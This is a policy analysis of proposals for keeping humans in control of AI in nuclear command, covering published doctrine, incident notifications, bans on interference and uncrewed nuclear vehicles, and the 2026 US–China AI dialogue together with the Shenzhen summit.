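The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad principle into "operational safeguards". Several proposals try to do this without foreign inspectors.

The simplest measure is published doctrine, in which each government would describe the steps in its nuclear command that a person must carry out. India has already published part of such a description, under which only a political council can authorise nuclear use and a separate executive council advises it. A public text gives a country's own officers a rule to follow and lets other governments notice when it changes, but it can be vague or false. Saalman finds that the United States publishes far more about nuclear command than China does, which makes it hard to compare where each applies human control. China's white paper of November 2025 returned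 to a general formula on human control of "relevant weapons systems", without naming nuclear ones. Jiang suggests that Washington and Beijing start by exchanging their definitions of human control, which would at least show whether they promised the same thing in 2024.

In exchanges on testing, the sides would discuss how each checks whether its AI is reliable. Perry World House, which has started a project to find measures that both Beijing and Washington could accept, thinks AI's commercial origins would help. Companies' standards and testing practices are partly public, so an agreement can refer to them more easily than to a secret military programme. It also argues that rapid progress in AI need not make an agreement obsolete, because armed forces adopt new technology slowly. This second argument may be too optimistic, since the US nuclear command already calls AI integral to its mission.

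There is a precedent for sharing safety methods. Su and colleagues cite past cooperation on permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. These locks are easy to share because a rival that copies them gains safety but no military advantage. Test results for a warning system are riskier to share. If China learned that an American detector often missed low-flying missiles, it would know which missiles to build. The two sides could discuss methods and keep the results secret, but then neither would learn how well the other's system worked. Test results also apply only to the version tested, and the next update may behave differently.

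Notifications would extend to AI the practice of warning a rival before a missile test. A government could report that a warning system had malfunctioned, or that an uncrewed vehicle had stopped responding. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) treats as a confidence-building measure. Such measures are voluntary, with no enforcement or verification, and are meant to reduce the risk of accidental escalation by making rivals less opaque to each other. A message can prevent a panic even if nobody can check every detail. But the government would have to admit an embarrassing failure to its main rival within minutes, perhaps before its own engineers understood it, and in a grave crisis the rival might suspect a trick.

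A ban on interference would cover the case that both readings of the pledge leave out. Jiang proposes that the two countries refrain from attacking the AI in each other's nuclear command, including by corrupting its training data. Detection is somewhat easier here, because each government can search its own networks for intruders without access to anyone else's. A government that found an intruder would still have to work out who it was. Su and colleagues mention the danger that a third party attacks a command system to provoke a conflict between two others.

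Spying also complicates the ban, because a hacker who enters a network to read messages can often use the same access to disable it. A defender therefore can't easily tell espionage from preparation for an attack, and no large intelligence service is likely to give up the espionage. The governments would also have to agree on which networks are off limits, and a list of them would show an attacker what to target. Many of these networks carry both nuclear and conventional traffic. The Arms Control Association warns that an attack on a conventional command system could look like a threat to the nuclear arsenal if the two share equipment. A ban limited to purely nuclear systems would not address that danger, while a wider one would restrict operations that armed forces regard as an ordinary part of war.

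Su and colleagues also propose a ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles, as does Jiang, who would begin with a promise not to deploy such weapons in disputed areas such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea, and work towards a treaty. Vehicles are easier to see than software, and most governments would have little to give up because few such weapons exist. But Russia would have to give up Poseidon, and it is hard to tell from the outside whether a drone carries a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues suggest that the ban might have to cover every uncrewed vehicle that could carry one, which would make it much less popular.

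### Whether an uncheckable pledge is worth having

Dodge and Hochberg think that agreements of this kind do harm because they would bind only the United States. American courts and officials enforce treaties, they argue, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its own members ignored the rules. They cite German rearmament under the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of arms control agreements. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 may be an even better example, because it has no inspections and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme while it was a party.

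Other critics want more regulation. Su and colleagues quote experts who believe that promises of human control without benchmarks provide "little more than an illusion of safety". Officials from countries without nuclear weapons have privately complained that the principle may make it seem legitimate for a human to start a nuclear war. Lin takes a position between these critics and the diplomats. He would have governments limit their own use of AI without relying on a rival to do the same, and start with low-stakes uses such as predicting when a part will fail.

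Defenders of the pledge can point to an agreement that was just as hard to check. In 1994 the United States and Russia promised to stop aiming their strategic missiles at each other. Neither could confirm that the other had complied, and either could restore the old targets within minutes. The agreement did nothing to prevent a deliberate attack, but American missiles would now be set to land in the ocean if launched by accident, which benefited Russia even though it could not inspect their guidance computers.

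A pledge of human control could work in a similar way, mainly by influencing officials at home. Suppose an engineer proposes to save 90 seconds by letting software forward an alarm without an officer's approval. If the president has publicly promised human control, a lawyer or a cautious general can cite that promise against the proposal, and the engineer's superiors have to explain why they want an exception. This protects against careless automation, which is more likely to lead to a war started by a machine than a leader deliberately handing over the decision. The argument is more convincing for the United States, where Congress and the press can ask questions, than for China or Russia. But Chinese and Russian officials also have reason to be wary of contradicting something their president has signed.

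The pledge would also require little change, since all three governments say they already follow the principle. Jiang admits that his proposals fall far short of verifiable assurances, but argues that doing nothing would only make mutual suspicion worse. Dodge and Hochberg's objection is strongest where cheating would bring an advantage. Secretly using AI to find submarines, for example, would give a country an advantage over one that had renounced the practice. The country would gain much less from secretly letting a machine launch its missiles, because a threat that nobody knows about can't deter anyone, and an accident would endanger the cheater as well.

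The second of the six cases is the exception. The Soviet Union built Perimeter partly to assure its leaders that retaliation would follow their deaths, and kept it secret even though publicity would have made it a better deterrent. A government that feared a sudden strike on its capital might want a fully automatic version for the same reason and also keep it secret. The narrow wording does not clearly forbid this, and outsiders would be unlikely to discover it. Negotiators could forbid it by adding a sentence that requires a living person to approve each launch after the attack has begun. Russia might find that sentence harder to accept than the one Biden and Xi agreed on.

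## The separate US–China talks on AI

The US and China had agreed in September on a channel for discussing AI without Russia, and it was already in place while the three governments argued over the agenda for Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promoted the channel in a speech on 10 November, the day before the South China Morning Post published its story about three-way talks on AI in nuclear command.

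### From Beijing in May to Washington in September

The idea goes back at least to Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the two delegations were discussing guardrails and would set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. Because that danger came from outside both governments, it was easier for the rivals to discuss than anything inside their own armed forces.

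Xinhua published the official text, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), after Xi's state visit to Washington of 23–25 September. Its seventh item establishes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. It schedules the dialogue's "next exchange" for November, which implies that officials had already met. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on 24 September that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. It can only have been the first under Trump, because Biden's officials had held AI talks with China in Geneva in 2024.

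The two governments use different names for the talks. The White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It also announced that the two leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. Elsewhere "superintelligence" usually means a machine far more capable than any human, but the Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, so the talks are not limited to hypothetical future systems.

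It is less clear who leads the dialogue. The Chinese list names nobody. Bessent has been its main public voice on the American side, which suggests the Treasury plays a large part. The blog post *Bessent says a U.S.-China AI dialogue framework is now on paper* (Mark, 2026), which relays the Japanese news agency Kyodo, connects the framework to Bessent's talks in New York with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, his counterpart in the trade negotiations. The two men may supervise the dialogue jointly, or they may only have settled its outline while meeting about tariffs.

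### What Bessent announced in November

Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", and to have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

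Bessent seems mostly to have described what the two governments had already agreed in September, including the session due in November, though Sputnik's report of a "new round" of dialogue could suggest that he had announced something more. It is unclear whether the November session took place, since neither the Chinese readout of the Shenzhen meeting nor the press report of Bessent's remarks afterwards mentions one.

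Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that no public statement explained who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert. The two governments might also disagree about what counts as a "serious incident". If criminals used a Chinese model to hack American hospitals, Washington would probably want a warning, but Beijing might see an ordinary crime unconnected to the Chinese government.

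### Whether the dialogue covers nuclear command

Neither government has announced nuclear command as a subject of the dialogue. The Chinese list covers military matters in a separate paragraph after the eight numbered results. In that paragraph, which does not mention AI, the two armed forces agree to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

Bessent's phrase about human judgment is broad enough to include nuclear weapons if both sides want it to. But officials who test commercial models can't negotiate about warning centres. The Pentagon and the Chinese military would have to take part, and neither has been announced as a participant. China could at least send diplomats who know both subjects. Its foreign ministry's arms control department handles AI and nuclear weapons, while Washington divides the work among several agencies, according to AsiaOne's *US, China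 security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

This weakens the theory that officials left AI out of the three-way declaration because they had moved discussion of AI and nuclear weapons to the US–China talks. They may have done so privately, but nothing in the announced programme shows it.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump said he and Xi both thought guardrails were good, a change of tone from September, when he had said he was reluctant to add them because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. He may have changed his mind, or he may have meant limits on American companies in September and limits on armies in November.

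Bessent gave more detail on 20 November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he counts the agreement among the major achievements of Trump's trip. He described it in three ways in one interview:

- humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes;
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions";
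- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first version would apply to a drone that chooses its own target. The last would allow a general to approve an operation and leave the drones to choose their targets. The narrower versions are more likely to reflect American policy, since Washington was reportedly refusing to negotiate limits on autonomous weapons.

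Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in the remarks AsiaOne quotes, but a nuclear strike is a major military operation. As he described it, the agreement is broader than the sentence Biden and Xi accepted in Lima in 2024, because it also covers conventional war, but weaker, because someone can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it. It is still the closest the second Trump administration is known to have come to renewing the Lima promise with China.

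The Chinese readout supports Bessent's account only in part. According to Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The readout presents this as Xi's view and does not mention guardrails, military decisions or nuclear weapons. It says Trump proposed more cooperation on farm products, energy and "superintelligence". It lists two joint results, an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship and a shared view that the meeting had been constructive.

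Xi had made nearly the same point about human control in September, according to Xinhua. So Bessent may have combined a familiar Chinese principle with Trump's agreement and described the result as a military commitment. Or Xi may have accepted something more specific that Chinese officials left out, as they did at first after Lima. Until Beijing publishes a fuller account of Shenzhen, the only evidence for the military agreement is one American official's statement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), published nine days after the meeting, observed that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

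The two countries continued to compete despite the understanding. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent argued that competition had "nothing to do with" a promise to involve humans in major operations. That is plausible, since such a promise doesn't require either country to slow its research or share its chips.

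### The proposals from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Experts had published much more specific ideas in the second week of September. *Advancing human control of military AI*, published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, includes one set of proposals by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and another by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Both have taken part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing have run since 2019.

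They address the danger that one country's AI system could interfere with the other's nuclear command network, leaving that government minutes to decide whether it is under attack. For example, an American warning centre might lose data from a satellite, and technicians might trace the fault to Chinese military software. Sisson points out that such a system could have malfunctioned, gone beyond its instructions or fallen under someone else's control. American officers would have no quick way to find out whether Beijing had ordered the interference.

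AsiaOne summarises what each author wants:

| Subject | Sisson | Jiang |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks on nuclear command | Only a human may start one that uses AI | AI may not attack on its own |
| Decision to use nuclear weapons | – | AI may not decide on its own |
| Infrastructure | Only a human may start an AI-enabled attack on strategically important systems | Protections for energy, finance, healthcare and similar systems |
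| Meaning of human control | – | A shared definition |
| Communication | – | A military hotline for AI incidents |

The two proposals are nearly the same on nuclear command. Both would cover attacks on another country's command system, which a pledge of human control does not, but they would still permit a cyberattack that a person had ordered. Jiang has argued elsewhere for a much stronger rule, that the US and China should not attack the AI in each other's nuclear command at all.

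Sisson and Jiang differ more in how much they ask for. Sisson concentrates on who may start an attack. Jiang also wants the governments to prepare for accidents and to define "meaningful human control", so that they can't use the same term for different levels of automation. Jiang seems to have the better case on accidents. A rule about who may start an attack makes an accidental attack less likely, but it doesn't help officers who have just lost a satellite, because they can't see whether a human gave the order.

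Jiang also describes a danger that Sisson's rule may not cover. One country's defensive AI could respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other could take the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understands what happened. Whether a human "started" that exchange depends on whether an automatic response counts as an attack.

His hotline would let a government say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts the value of the existing military hotline, because Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". A crisis lasting minutes would be over by then. The hotline would work better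 if Beijing authorised duty officers in advance to send a short holding message, but the Chinese leadership would then have to delegate a kind of decision it prefers to keep.

Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on two weeks later resembles Jiang's hotline, but it is not officially described as a military line, and according to Mark, Washington was already proposing an emergency hotline before the leaders met.

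### Two countries or three

Russia's arsenal is the best reason to include it. The Federation of American Scientists' estimates show how much of the three countries' nuclear forces each format would cover:

| Countries in the pledge | Share of stockpiled warheads | Share of deployed warheads |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 50% | 50% |
| United States and Russia | 93% | 99% |
| All three | 100% | 100% |

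Deployed warheads matter most here because a mistaken warning is most dangerous when weapons are ready to fire. By this measure China, Washington's partner in the AI talks, is less important than Russia. The table somewhat understates China's importance because China's arsenal is growing.

Russia also has more automation to explain. A promise between Washington and Beijing would not touch Perimeter or the Poseidon underwater vehicle.

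A third country also makes it harder to identify an attacker. If an unknown program disrupted American nuclear command and Beijing credibly denied responsibility, suspicion would move to Moscow. Washington could rule out only one of them through a two-way channel. Washington and Moscow could use their existing risk reduction centres to send a message about an AI incident, but China is not part of that arrangement.

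The war in Ukraine is the main drawback of including Russia. Putin had proposed the three-way meeting partly to get a settlement on his terms, so he might have expected something in return for signing an agreement on AI. According to Reuters, the meeting was a diplomatic coup for him and raised new questions among American allies about Trump's closeness to Putin and Xi. European leaders met separately in Berlin the same day. Talks that include Russia can also collapse because of the war, as the US–Russian dialogue on strategic stability did in 2022. But two-way talks with China are fragile too. Beijing let the nuclear talks of 2023 lapse over American arms for Taiwan.

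Russia's smaller role in AI is a good reason to leave it out of some subjects. Its economy is barely a tenth the size of China's, and sanctions bar most of its businesses from trading with the West. In an exchange on how to test the most advanced models, it would probably learn much more than it contributed. Its smaller role matters far less for nuclear command, because a country can automate much of a launch without advanced AI, as Russia's Perimeter system shows.

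Washington and Beijing could therefore discuss model testing between themselves and leave the promise about nuclear weapons open to all three governments. Trump and Xi could put Bessent's version in writing when they meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, then invite Putin to join. This would be quicker than negotiating among three governments from the start. But Moscow might refuse a text it had not helped to write, much as China refused to endorse the Seoul blueprint in 2024.
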